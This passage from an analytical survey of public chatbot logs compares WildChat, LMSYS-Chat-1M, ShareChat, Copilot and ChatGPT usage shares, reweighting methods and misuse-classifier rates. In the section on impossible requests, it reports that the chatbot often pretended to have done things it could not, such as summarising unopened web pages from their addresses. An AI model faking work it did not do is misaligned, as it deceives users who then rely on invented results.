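|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | "Assisting or creative writing" | 1,000 in English, first release | 61.9% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Any request for imaginative content | 573,453 in English, first release | 34% |
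| Hicke and Tomlinson | Creative writing | Those of less active users | 21.6% |
| *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* | "Write fiction" | 37,845 from Australia, to July 2025 | 8.5% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Any request for imaginative content | One per user, first release | 7.1% |

The gap between 61.9% and 34% is mostly a matter of definition, since both figures are shares of English conversations in the same release. The 61.9% category, "assisting or creative writing", presumably includes essays, reports and emails as well as fiction, so the figure is not the share of creative writing alone.

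Gupta and colleagues also used a broad definition, in their case of fiction. They first excluded conversations whose vocabulary suggested they were not fiction. They then used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify each remaining conversation, based on up to three exchanges from its start, by whether the user wanted something imaginative or "not grounded in real-world facts". The instructions gave the example "What if Arya was a Lady?", a question about a character in *Game of Thrones*. Role play also counted as fiction.

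All three researchers also labelled 300 random conversations by hand, and they agreed very closely on which were fiction (average kappa 0.90). By their consensus, 97% of the conversations the classifier labelled fiction were fiction, and it found 94% of all the fiction conversations. Correcting for both kinds of error would raise fiction's share only from 34% to about 35%, so the classifier's mistakes explain almost none of the differences in the table.

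A simple search for "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene" gave nearly the same total, matching 35% of the conversations, but the two methods agreed on only about half of the conversations they found. The search picked up programming scripts and missed stories whose prompts used none of the four words.

The Australian figure of 8.5% is lower partly because "Write fiction" is one of 24 categories, and a conversation can have only one. Role play, brainstorming and editing a user's own draft have separate categories, so some conversations that Gupta and colleagues would count go elsewhere. The study also uses the public version of WildChat-4.8M, which excludes conversations flagged as toxic. In the first release, 35% of the fiction conversations were flagged, compared with 17% of all English conversations. Removing all flagged conversations would lower fiction's share there from 34% to about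 27%. The scripted traffic in the later release also reduces fiction's share.

Hicke and Tomlinson's 21.6% excludes the most active users, and with them many of the repeated stories, so it should be below 34%. But it is also three times the 7.1% that Gupta and colleagues found with one conversation per user, which is harder to explain. "Creative writing" may include slogans, song lyrics and the templated requests for Midjourney prompts, which Hicke and Tomlinson kept in their main analysis. Less active users can also have several conversations each. The published shares don't show how much each of these contributes to the difference.

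The share of users who ever asked for a story must be higher than 7.1%, because the researchers kept only one conversation per person. Someone who asked for fiction in one conversation out of ten had only a one-in-ten chance of being counted as a fiction user. Estimating the share who asked at least once would require checking all of each person's conversations.

### Who asks for the stories

Of the fiction conversations, 49% involve fan fiction and 27% are sexually explicit. Both are probably underestimates, since the classifier missed 15% of the fan fiction and 31% of the explicit material in the hand-labelled sample.

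The most active 2% of fiction users account for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. With an estimated total of about 10,000 fiction users, that is roughly 200 people with more than 156,000 conversations, or close to 800 each. Much of the WildChat data on fiction therefore reflects the tastes of this small group. Gupta and colleagues think similar users probably exist on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but acknowledge that they can't tell from this log.

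These people ask for the same thing over and over. The most prolific user started nearly the same story, based on the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, thousands of times over several months. The prompts often stopped mid-sentence for the chatbot to finish. The user who wrote the time-travel story had more than 900 conversations in eleven months, switching between that story, made-up news articles and fan fiction about a Korean drama. The researchers call the first type of user an "infinite story demander" and the second a "story cycler".

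To measure repetition, the researchers grouped each user's opening prompts by similarity and calculated 1 − (groups / conversations). A user whose ten conversations fall into four groups scores 60%. The average was 42% for users with at least two fiction conversations, 69% for the most active 2% of them and 85% for the ten most active. Part of this increase occurs because the maximum possible score rises with the number of conversations, from 50% for two to 99.9% for a thousand. An average of 42% is therefore high for a group that includes many light users, and repeating similar prompts seems to be common among them too.

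As with image prompts, a repeated request can be a sign of enjoyment or dissatisfaction. Gupta and colleagues favour the first explanation, but they also found evidence of dissatisfaction. The most prolific user would restart from the same prompt several times, then add part of a chatbot reply to the prompt and continue from there, presumably after finally getting a good reply. Only interviews could show how often each happens.

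Requests for fiction were also long, with a median opening prompt of 103 words. Many specified the characters, the plot and small details such as a scarf from a market, but users often left the dialogue to the chatbot. Its replies averaged 385 words, about the length of a scene or a very short story.

### Habits of wording

People tend to settle quickly on a way of asking, whatever they ask for. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied the opening prompts of 139,535 conversations by 7,955 users from WildChat's first release. It used a version of the data that separates the task from the wording around it. In "Please write a Python program that sorts names", the program is the task, and the "please" and the form of the sentence are the wording.

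The researchers counted a task or a wording as a new type if its embedding was far enough from the embeddings of everything the user had written before. Among 2,032 long-term users, the number of task types rose steadily, by about 0.65 per conversation, while the number of wordings grew logarithmically, slowing over time. An average user has tried about 14 types of task after 20 conversations, but only three or four ways of phrasing them, according to the fitted formulas. Two of those wordings typically appear within the first five conversations.

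When the researchers shuffled the order of each user's conversations, the differences between neighbouring prompts no longer shrank over time, so the trend isn't just a result of having more earlier prompts to match. Users also didn't move toward a common style, as they might if everyone were discovering what works best. Hicke and Tomlinson similarly found that individual Copilot users changed much less than the service as a whole.

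People also tend to keep using words from their early conversations. Those who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Across 13 such words and phrases, early users' later rate was about 6 to 49 times that of everyone else. Zhu and colleagues tried to rule out the obvious explanation, that polite people are polite throughout, with a statistical model that gives each user a personal tendency to use the word. The link remained strong, but the same tendency affects whether the word appears in the first five conversations, so the model can't really separate an early habit from a lasting trait. The researchers rightly say that their data can't support causal claims.

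The same caution applies to their finding that users whose early prompts varied more in wording stayed longer. Curious people may both experiment more and come back more often, in which case encouraging newcomers to vary their prompts would not make them stay longer.

Requests for emotional support differed more in wording from a user's other prompts than any other kind of task did. Wording also changed when 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their first GPT-4 prompts differed more from their last GPT-3.5 prompts than those last prompts differed from each other. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a return to experimenting, but it could also reflect the time between the two sets of prompts, or people saving different tasks for the stronger model.

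A user's first five conversations in WildChat may not be their first five with a chatbot, because ChatGPT had been public for months when the log began and a person with a new network address looks like a new user. The study is good evidence that people have stable habits, but weaker evidence about when they form them.

### Requests the chatbot could not carry out

Some users' habits come from mistaken beliefs about what the system can do. WildChat is useful for studying this because its settings are public. The chatbot could not search the web, run code, open files or remember earlier conversations, and it handled only text.

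O'Brien and colleagues searched 11,429 Python conversations for such mistakes. After cleaning, 754 candidates remained, and 450 of these contained at least one mistake. That is 3.9% of the conversations searched, and it is best read as a minimum. Some of the 450 users may have made the mistakes deliberately to test the chatbot.

The chatbot often failed to correct the mistake. It openly refused in only a minority of the 450 conversations, and in others it answered with qualifications or pretended to have done what the user asked. Among the most frequent misconceptions, it refused least often when the task was easy to fake. This makes sense because a chatbot has no easy way to fake a picture in a text-only chat. But it can write a believable summary of a web page it can't open by using the words in the address, which gives the user no reason to stop pasting links.

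The counts describe a text-only service in 2023 and 2024. Many current chatbots can search the web and run code, so the same prompts would often be reasonable today. How the chatbot responded is more likely to remain relevant, because every product has some limits that users don't know about.

### Failures that users do not mention

Users may not complain about a wrong answer if it is believable. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how often this happens in 100,000 English WildChat conversations. They left out immediate refusals and conversations tagged as explicit or adversarial. Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than those in the log, judged that something had gone wrong in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no open sign of a problem. The failure was visible in 12% and mixed in 9%.

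In 63% of the conversations, the user sends one prompt and leaves, with no chance to complain in the log. Among conversations with more than one turn, the invisible share falls from 79% to 50%. The lower figure is still high, and it better measures how often users stay silent when they could have objected.

The most common type of invisible failure is the "walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly. Satisfied users also leave without a word, so some walkaways may not be failures. The next most common types are more clearly failures. In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot answers a different request from the one the user meant, and neither notices. In a "confidence trap", the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

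To label each conversation, three AI models first tagged every turn with signals such as "user expresses frustration". Opus 4.6 then judged the conversation from a summary of those signals, without seeing the text. Potts and Sudhof chose this method because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed 94% of the time when using it, compared with 86% when they read the conversations themselves. But two models that read the same short summary will agree more often than two that read a long transcript, and any mistake in the summary affects both. The high agreement therefore doesn't show that people would call 63% of these conversations failures.

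The failure rate also reflects older models. Potts and Sudhof had four newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, answer 2,000 prompts from single-turn conversations. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10%. Opus 4.6 judged its own answers along with the rest, but the drop is large and also appears for OpenAI's models. No user saw the new answers, so it means little that most of the remaining failures were again invisible. Giving more than the user asked for became more common, with the tag rising from 17.2% of the original replies to 27.9% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

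### How often users question an answer

Biswas and Lin studied the same subject by looking at how users replied to answers. They paired 489,283 answers from ShareChat and WildChat with the user's next message, and kept the 368,644 pairs in which the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. A language model then sorted the replies. "Are you sure?" counts as checking, and "The notice says Monday" counts as challenging. A reply that does neither counts as accepting, even if the user privately doubted the answer.

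Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these pairs (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). One person reviewed 200 replies the model had labelled as checking and 200 it had labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels. This suggests that most of the labels are correct, but the review did not measure how many cases the model missed.

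The figure of more than a quarter is consistent with the large number of silent users because the two studies use different denominators. Biswas and Lin count only answers that received a reply. If a chatbot gives 100 answers, and users reply to 40 and question 10, they have questioned 25% of the answers they replied to but only 10% of all answers. A company that counted complaints only among replies would therefore overestimate how closely people examine what they read.

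Almost a third of the answers (31.9%) referred to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. Users who doubted an answer without one had to search elsewhere, which the logs don't record, or ask the same chatbot.

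## How far the public logs differ from ordinary use

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) sorts LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-4.8M into OpenAI's categories for ChatGPT, so the two public logs can be compared with ChatGPT's own traffic. By its figures, about a third of the records in each log would have to change category for the log's mix to match ChatGPT's.

### The same categories for ChatGPT and two logs

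Chang and colleagues were building a test of how well models write step-by-step instructions, and wanted to know how often people ask for them. They took ChatGPT's figures from the usage study by Chatterji and colleagues and had a classifier label both logs under the same rules. The table runs from the category that WildChat most underrepresents, in percentage points, to the one it most overrepresents:

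| Category | ChatGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific information | 18.3% | 13.5% | 8.7% |
| How-to advice | 8.5% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 5.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Personal writing or communication | 8.0% | 7.4% | 4.0% |
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| Mathematical calculation | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Products to buy | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
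| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Other media | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Analysing an image | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cooking and recipes | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Questions about the model | 0.4% | 4.7% | 1.1% |
| Creative ideas | 3.9% | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| Other or unknown | 4.1% | 3.1% | 5.2% |
| Games and role play | 0.4% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Arguments or summaries | 3.6% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
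| Translation | 4.5% | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| Creating an image | 4.2% | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| Editing or critique of the user's text | 10.6% | 6.5% | 13.2% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| Fiction | 1.4% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Data analysis | 0.4% | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| Greetings and chitchat | 2.0% | 5.8% | 8.1% |

Programming makes up two to three times as large a share of the logs as it does of ChatGPT use, and fiction makes up four to five times as large a share. The share for health and self-care is only a fifth to a quarter of what it is on ChatGPT. Visitors to the LMSYS site asked about the model itself in 4.7% of conversations, which makes sense on a site for comparing models.

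Chang and colleagues attribute the skew to both logs coming from open, unrestricted services rather than a finished product, so they use the ChatGPT column to describe how common how-to questions are. The consent notice may also have discouraged some people from asking WildChat's chatbot about a rash or a miscarriage, though people still asked it for erotic fiction.

The similar shares for image creation in WildChat (6.1%) and ChatGPT (4.2%) are misleading, because WildChat's chatbot could only write text. Many of WildChat's image-creation records probably come from templated requests for Midjourney prompts, which equal about 4.5% of the public release. The template for the chatty character Zexy, with another 6.3%, could also explain much of the surplus in greetings.

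### Messages and conversations

Chang and colleagues label all three columns as percentages of conversations, but the ChatGPT column counts messages. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study by Chatterji and colleagues, the researchers randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations and classified each message separately. The mistake is easy to make because OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations, and even the study's abstract gives the leading topics' share of "all conversations".

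A topic's share of messages can be very different from its share of conversations. If 5% of conversations are about programming and have six messages each, while all the others have two, programming makes up 13.6% of messages. If coding conversations on ChatGPT are longer than average, their share of conversations is below 4.2%, and the gap between ChatGPT and the logs is wider than it looks; if they are shorter, the gap is narrower. Outsiders can't convert between the two measures because the Signals files contain only shares of messages.

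This is a good reason to ignore differences of a point or two, but it doesn't explain the largest ones well. Health conversations on ChatGPT would have to be more than five times as long as the rest for length alone to account for the gap in health questions.

### Total variation distance

Total variation distance (TVD) combines the differences into one number. For each category, take the gap between the two shares and ignore its sign, then add up the gaps and halve the total:

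TVD = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of category *i* on ChatGPT and *q*ᵢ is its share of the log. The result is 0 if all the shares match and 1 if ChatGPT and the log have no category in common. Halving the total prevents double counting, since a log with too much of one category must have too little of another.

In WildChat, the share of greetings is 6.1 percentage points higher than on ChatGPT, data analysis is 4.8 points higher, and programming and fiction are each 4.6 points higher. Eight other categories have smaller surpluses, which add up to 12.2 points. The total is 32.3 points, so the distance between WildChat and ChatGPT is 0.32. The distance between LMSYS-Chat-1M and ChatGPT is also 0.32, and programming alone contributes 9 points of it. The two logs are 0.26 apart, so they differ from each other nearly as much as each differs from ChatGPT. Appearing in both logs is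 therefore a fairly serious test of a finding, although both services attracted people interested in the technology.

The distance depends on how finely the researcher divides the data, so it is only meaningful alongside the list of categories used. Under OpenAI's seven broad headings, it falls to 0.22 for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.24 for WildChat. Writing accounts for similar shares of LMSYS-Chat-1M (29.9%) and ChatGPT use (28.1%) because differences within the heading largely cancel out. LMSYS-Chat-1M has five times ChatGPT's share of fiction and less than a third of its share of translation.

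### WildChat and Microsoft's Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with 812,650 conversations that 11,905 people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of that year, so most of these people were probably new to it. They divided the Copilot users into low-activity (active on 1 to 10 days), middle (11 to 25 days) and high-activity (26 or more days) groups.

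GPT-4o-mini labelled both sets of conversations under the same instructions, which removes one common reason for studies to disagree. The researchers averaged over each day a person was active, then over that person's days, then over the people in a group, so someone who sent 200 requests in one afternoon counts no more than someone who sent two.

| Subject | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity | WildChat, high activity |
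|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
| Professional writing | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Frequent Copilot users asked for more programming and creative writing than occasional users did, and asked less about travel and shopping. In WildChat, even people who appeared on only a few days asked for a lot of programming and creative writing.

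To compare whole distributions, Hicke and Tomlinson used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It first averages two distributions *P* and *Q* into a mixture *M*, then measures how far each is from that mixture:

JSD = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ)

A value of 0 means the distributions are identical. The scale differs from that of total variation distance. For example, if 90% of requests on one service and 50% on another are for facts, and the rest are for writing, the total variation distance is 0.40 but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.15 (using base-2 logarithms).

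WildChat's requests are more like those of high-activity Copilot users than those of low-activity ones. Its divergence from high-activity users is 0.26 for intent (the kind of task) and 0.19 for subject, compared with 0.34 and 0.28 for low-activity users. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that power users are overrepresented in WildChat, probably because its chatbot was on Hugging Face. Most addresses in WildChat appear only once, so most of its users don't seem to have come back often. Their requests may resemble those of frequent Copilot users because they had already had plenty of practice elsewhere.

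"Power users" only partly describes WildChat's users. Its low-activity users asked for creative writing more than three times as often as Copilot's most active group did. On Copilot, people who were active on more days also had more conversations per day, sent more messages in each and wrote longer sentences. In WildChat, these measures jump between people seen on one day and people seen on two or more, but show no clear trend after that. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that the unreliable link between addresses and people could hide a real trend.

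Copilot is an odd standard for ordinary chatbot use because it was part of a search engine. At the start of the study period, 62.4% of its conversations were simple lookups and 5.3% were attempts to find a website, which WildChat users almost never asked for. Some of the difference between the two datasets therefore comes from comparing a search page with a chat page. The Copilot data also come only from the English-language interface, and Microsoft had removed likely bots, while WildChat includes many languages and some conversations sent by scripts. The comparison is good evidence that WildChat's users differ from those of one mainstream product, but the exact values would probably change with another product.

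Several trends even ran in opposite directions on Copilot and in WildChat, so a researcher who relied on WildChat would have got them backwards for Copilot. Messages per conversation and the length of users' sentences rose by about half on Copilot during the six months, but both fell slightly in WildChat. Requests to gather information for more complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2% on Copilot and fell from 22.7% to 11.3% in WildChat.

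### ChatGPT use is changing too

The ChatGPT shares in Chang and colleagues' table describe use between May 2024 and July 2025. OpenAI's Signals data now extend to September 2026 and use the same classifier instructions. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 files of the October release. Here are four of the seven headings, with the logs' shares added up from the narrower categories:

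| Heading | ChatGPT, July 2024 | ChatGPT, September 2026 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% | 29.9% | 35.1% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% | 18.1% | 15.5% |
| Multimedia | 2.0% | 8.8% | 1.0% | 6.4% |

The combined share of writing and technical help in ChatGPT use fell by 21.6 percentage points between July 2024 and September 2026, so the total variation distance between use in those two months is at least 0.22. Under the same headings, the distance between WildChat and the earlier ChatGPT study is 0.24. Even a perfectly representative sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 would therefore be almost as far from current use as WildChat was from the use in that study.

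Some of the apparent excess of programming in WildChat-4.8M may reflect when the logs were collected rather than who used it. July 2024 is close to the middle of the collection period, and ChatGPT's shares of writing and technical help in that month were within two points of WildChat's. The date can't explain why WildChat has so little practical guidance, however, because ChatGPT's share was ten points higher even in July 2024.

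Work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of the Signals sample, but their number may still have grown. Chatterji and colleagues found that, through July 2025, work-related messages grew steadily while other messages grew even faster. The fall in technical help may be due to programmers moving to dedicated coding tools. The Signals data exclude OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex.

The mix of people sending messages also changed. Rijo reports that, among users whose first names could be classified, those with typically feminine names sent 42.2% of messages in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026. The share from adults aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%. New users don't account for all of the change in how people use AI. In the 2025 study, more than two thirds of the growth in non-work use came from changes within groups of people who had signed up at the same time, but on Copilot, Hicke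 and Tomlinson traced most of the change to new users. These findings may both be right, since the two studies measured different habits on different products.

Trends should be measured within a single release of the data. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, notes that writing and searches for information now each make up roughly one message in five, but that the share of searches has risen less than earlier figures suggested. Someone who compares the 2025 study with the latest Signals files might mistake a revision of the data for a change in behaviour.

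### What each yardstick leaves out

OpenAI's sample has a million messages a month in the latest release, but it doesn't cover all ChatGPT use. According to Rijo, it excludes business accounts, Codex, people under 18, people who have deleted their accounts and people who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data. Those who opt out of training may well ask about different things, since someone with a serious illness or a legal problem has more reason than most to do so.

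Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* provides figures that don't come from an AI company. Its panel of 65,689 US adults shared 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. A model classified each conversation under one of 28 main subjects, using only the person's messages. Health was the most common main subject, at 10.2% of conversations, ahead of work and image creation, and 49% of the panel had at least one conversation with health as a main or secondary subject.

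When the Rutgers researchers had a classifier check every conversation for health, and included emotional support, the share rose to 22%. OpenAI's figure is 5.7%. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI counts messages from many countries and its categories mix subjects with tasks. If a patient asks ChatGPT to shorten a letter to a surgeon, OpenAI would probably count it as editing, while the Rutgers researchers might count it as health. By any of the three figures, health is a much larger part of ChatGPT use than the 1.1% found in WildChat, but the figures don't establish whether it is five, nine or twenty times as large.

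The Rutgers panel is also opt-in and covers only one country. People willing to share a year of conversations with a university may be less private than others, or have less to hide. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes similar selection in the public logs and therefore doesn't use them to estimate how often AI users in general discuss politics. Rutgers University estimates that 7.8% of conversations among ChatGPT users in its panel involve politics, government or law.

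Anthropic's Economic Index, which reports on the use of Claude, is harder to compare with any of these. In 2025 it classified only messages matched to a job task, so its percentages leave out much of what people do in their free time. Its programming share is calculated from a narrower set of messages than OpenAI's, so it will look larger even if people behave in the same way.

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* classifies 61.1% of its WildChat conversations as work-related, compared with about a third of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's global figures. The gap is hard to interpret because the two studies describe work differently, even though they use the same categories. The Australian study includes academic activity, while OpenAI instructs its classifier to look for "work/employment", so a student's essay could count as work in the first study but not in the second.

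### Reweighting a log

If a researcher knows the shares in the target population, reweighting can make a log match them. Each record gets a weight:

weight = target share / log share

Weighting WildChat to match ChatGPT use gives each health conversation a weight of 5.7 / 1.1, or 5.2, and each fiction conversation a weight of 1.4 / 6.0, or 0.23. A request for specific information gets a weight of 2.1, and a programming request gets about 0.5.

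OpenAI also weights its sampled messages so that each day's share of the sample matches that day's share of the month's messages. No weight is above 1.5, and the weighting has little effect on the results. A record with a weight of 5.2 has far more influence.

Suppose a researcher reads 10,000 WildChat conversations and finds bad answers in 30% of the health conversations and 10% of all others. Only 110 conversations are about health, so the overall failure rate is 10.2%. Reweighting health to 5.7% of conversations raises the rate to 11.1%. The change is small because the other conversations still make up 94.3% of the total. Reweighting makes a large difference only when the thing being measured varies greatly between categories and the log's shares of those categories differ greatly from those in ordinary use.

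The price is a less precise estimate, because a few records now carry much of the weight. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision:

*n*ₑ = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

Here *w* is the weight of each record. When the weights come from category shares, the effective sample size equals the original sample size divided by Σ(*p*ᵢ² / *q*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the target share and *q*ᵢ is the log share. With WildChat as the log and ChatGPT as the target, the sum is 1.75, so the effective sample is about 57% of the original. The 10,000 conversations then have an effective sample size of around 5,700, and the margin of error grows by about a third. Health makes up 1.1% of WildChat's records but contributes about 17% of the sum. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, the effective sample is about 55% of the original.

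Heavy users make the loss worse. If one person wrote 40 of the 110 health conversations, a weight of 5.2 magnifies that person's habits.

Weights for very small categories are also unreliable. Image analysis makes up 0.6% of use on ChatGPT and 0.1% in WildChat, which gives it a weight of 6. But the 0.1% is rounded and could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, so the correct weight could be anywhere from about 4 to 12. It is usually safer to merge such a category with a similar one or to limit the largest weights, even though the reweighted log then no longer matches the target exactly.

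The weights also depend on the choice of target. Under the broad headings, multimedia records in WildChat get a weight of 0.92 with the 2025 study as the target and 1.38 with the September 2026 figures. The weight for technical help falls from 0.49 to 0.30. A researcher should therefore report which month the target comes from and give the unweighted result as well. A conclusion that holds with both targets and without weights depends little on this choice.

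### Differences that weights cannot correct

Reweighting assumes that the records within a category are a fair sample of that category in the target population. In the invented example, the researcher found bad answers in 30% of WildChat's health conversations. If ChatGPT users ask harder health questions and get bad answers to half of them, the true overall rate is 12.3%, but the reweighted estimate is still 11.1%.

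Such differences within a category are likely. In the Rutgers panel, mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers did. If few mothers used WildChat, probably few of its health conversations are about children, and giving every health record a weight of 5.2 doesn't change that. Image creation is a more extreme case. Its weight is 0.69, so a reweighted log would have the same share of image requests as ChatGPT, but many of them would still come from a script requesting Midjourney prompts.

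Conversations in the donated histories in *Bowling with ChatGPT* are also longer than those in WildChat. On average, they have more than three times as many turns and last 16.6 hours from start to finish, compared with 0.2 hours in WildChat. The average duration is high because some people return to the same conversation days later. A researcher could give WildChat's long conversations more weight to correct for the difference, but very few of them may be about health, so a handful of records would then represent a large part of the population.

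Another problem is that the logs record conversations with older models. This affects the opening prompts as well as the follow-up messages, because people learn what a system is good at. Someone who has seen GPT-3.5 fail at a tax calculation may not ask it to do another, and weighting the logs can't recover requests that were never made. Generating new replies to the old opening prompts with a newer model solves only part of the problem, since the prompts still reflect what people expected a chatbot to be able to do at the time.

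Reweighting a log can't add records of people using features the service didn't offer. WildChat's chatbot had no tools, so the log has no working examples of someone comparing today's boiler prices or uploading a spreadsheet for analysis. It does have failed attempts, but giving those more weight would only make failures a larger share of the data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), which uses WildChat to forecast how models will behave, therefore calls for public datasets that are more recent and include more tool use.

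## Measuring misuse, and why the rates vary

OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores text for sexual, hateful, violent and similar content, flagged 54,427 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, or about 5.4%. In the first WildChat release, that classifier or a second one, Detoxify, flagged 10.46% of users' turns. The first figure counts conversations with at least one flagged message, which the chatbot may have written, while the second counts single messages from users, so the difference doesn't show that WildChat's users misbehaved twice as often.

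| Log | Unit | Classifier | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Conversations | OpenAI | 5.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | User turns | OpenAI | 3.08% |
| WildChat, first release | User turns | OpenAI | 6.05% |
| WildChat, first release | User turns | OpenAI or Detoxify | 10.46% |
| WildChat, first release | User turns | OpenAI and Detoxify | 3.73% |
| WildChat-4.8M, full version | Conversations | Toxicity classifiers | 32.5% |
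| ShareChat | User turns | OpenAI | 2.9% |
| ShareChat | User turns | Detoxify | 4.1% |
| sharetrawl | Conversations | Two newer language models | 6.15% |

The fairest comparison is in *ShareChat*, which applies OpenAI's classifier to user turns in all three main logs. By that measure, WildChat's misuse rate is about twice that of the other two.

Rates per conversation are usually higher than rates per turn, because a long conversation has more turns that could be flagged. If a classifier flagged 3% of turns at random, 26% of ten-turn conversations would contain a flagged one. In practice, flagged turns cluster in the same conversations, so the difference is smaller. Length can't explain the 32.5% rate for the later WildChat release, where most conversations are short. Scripts may explain part of it, since one template that triggers a classifier can add thousands of flagged conversations.

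### Disallowed, offensive and dangerous

A flagged rate can include requests that break a service's rules but aren't dangerous, though people often read it as a rate of dangerous use. Some services allow erotic stories about two adults, for example, and others don't. Swearing at a chatbot is offensive, but it rarely hurts anyone. A polite request for help writing a fake bank email contains nothing offensive, but it could cost someone their savings.

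The classifier used for the early logs mostly detects the first two. Zhao and colleagues report that 88.5% of the WildChat turns flagged by OpenAI's classifier were sexual. That leaves about 0.7% of all user turns flagged for something else. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues report sexual content in 62% of the flagged conversations, harassment in 39% and violence in 17%, with some conversations in several categories. None of the five categories they list covers fraud, hacking or weapons. The self-harm category has 863 conversations, and some of those users may have been asking for help.

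Newer classifiers with broader categories produce very different results. In *sharetrawl*, a cheap language model screened each shared conversation, then Claude Opus 4.8 scored the suspicious ones from 0 to 100. Of 243,997 conversations, 14,998 scored 50 or more and were flagged. Misinformation appears in 84% of the flagged conversations and sexual content in only 13%. Cyber misuse appears in 483 (about 0.2% of the whole log), and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material in 326 (about 0.1%).

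Some of the contrast with WildChat comes from users' choices about what to publish, since few share their erotic role play. But OpenAI's older classifier had no misinformation category, so it could not have found misinformation in any log. The newer labels cover the whole conversation, so a false answer to an innocent question could presumably count as misinformation. These labels are therefore better evidence of what the log contains than of what users were trying to do.

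### How much the classifiers disagree

The two classifiers agreed on only 36% of the WildChat turns that either one flagged. Their kappa, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.49, so they agree far more than they would by chance, but not enough to be interchangeable. A researcher could report a rate of 3.73% by counting only the turns both classifiers flagged, or 10.46% by counting those flagged by either one.

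In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) provide a human standard for judging such classifiers. They sampled prompts sent to the Vicuna demo in April 2023, on the same website that LMSYS-Chat-1M draws from. Four researchers labelled the prompts. To save work, they treated a prompt as non-toxic if another classifier, Perspective, gave it a very low score. In a trial, this method missed one of 48 toxic prompts. Of 10,166 opening prompts, 7.18% were labelled toxic.

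They then tested existing classifiers on half of the prompts. Precision is the share of a classifier's flags that are right, and recall is the share of the real cases it finds. The last column below follows from those two numbers, assuming that the test half was also 7.18% toxic:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Implied flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | 84.3% | 11.7% | 1.0% |
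| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 2.1% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 88% |

These rates are for the same prompts. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor results to the classifiers' training data, which came mostly from social media, where people insult each other directly. Someone who asks a chatbot for a racist ranking, however, can do so in friendly words.

The rate also depends on the threshold. *ShareChat* counts a message as toxic when Detoxify's score exceeds 0.1, while *sharetrawl* requires at least 0.5. In *sharetrawl*, Detoxify flagged 1.69% of nearly two million turns, and another classifier, Llama Guard, flagged 4.80% with a threshold of 0.9.

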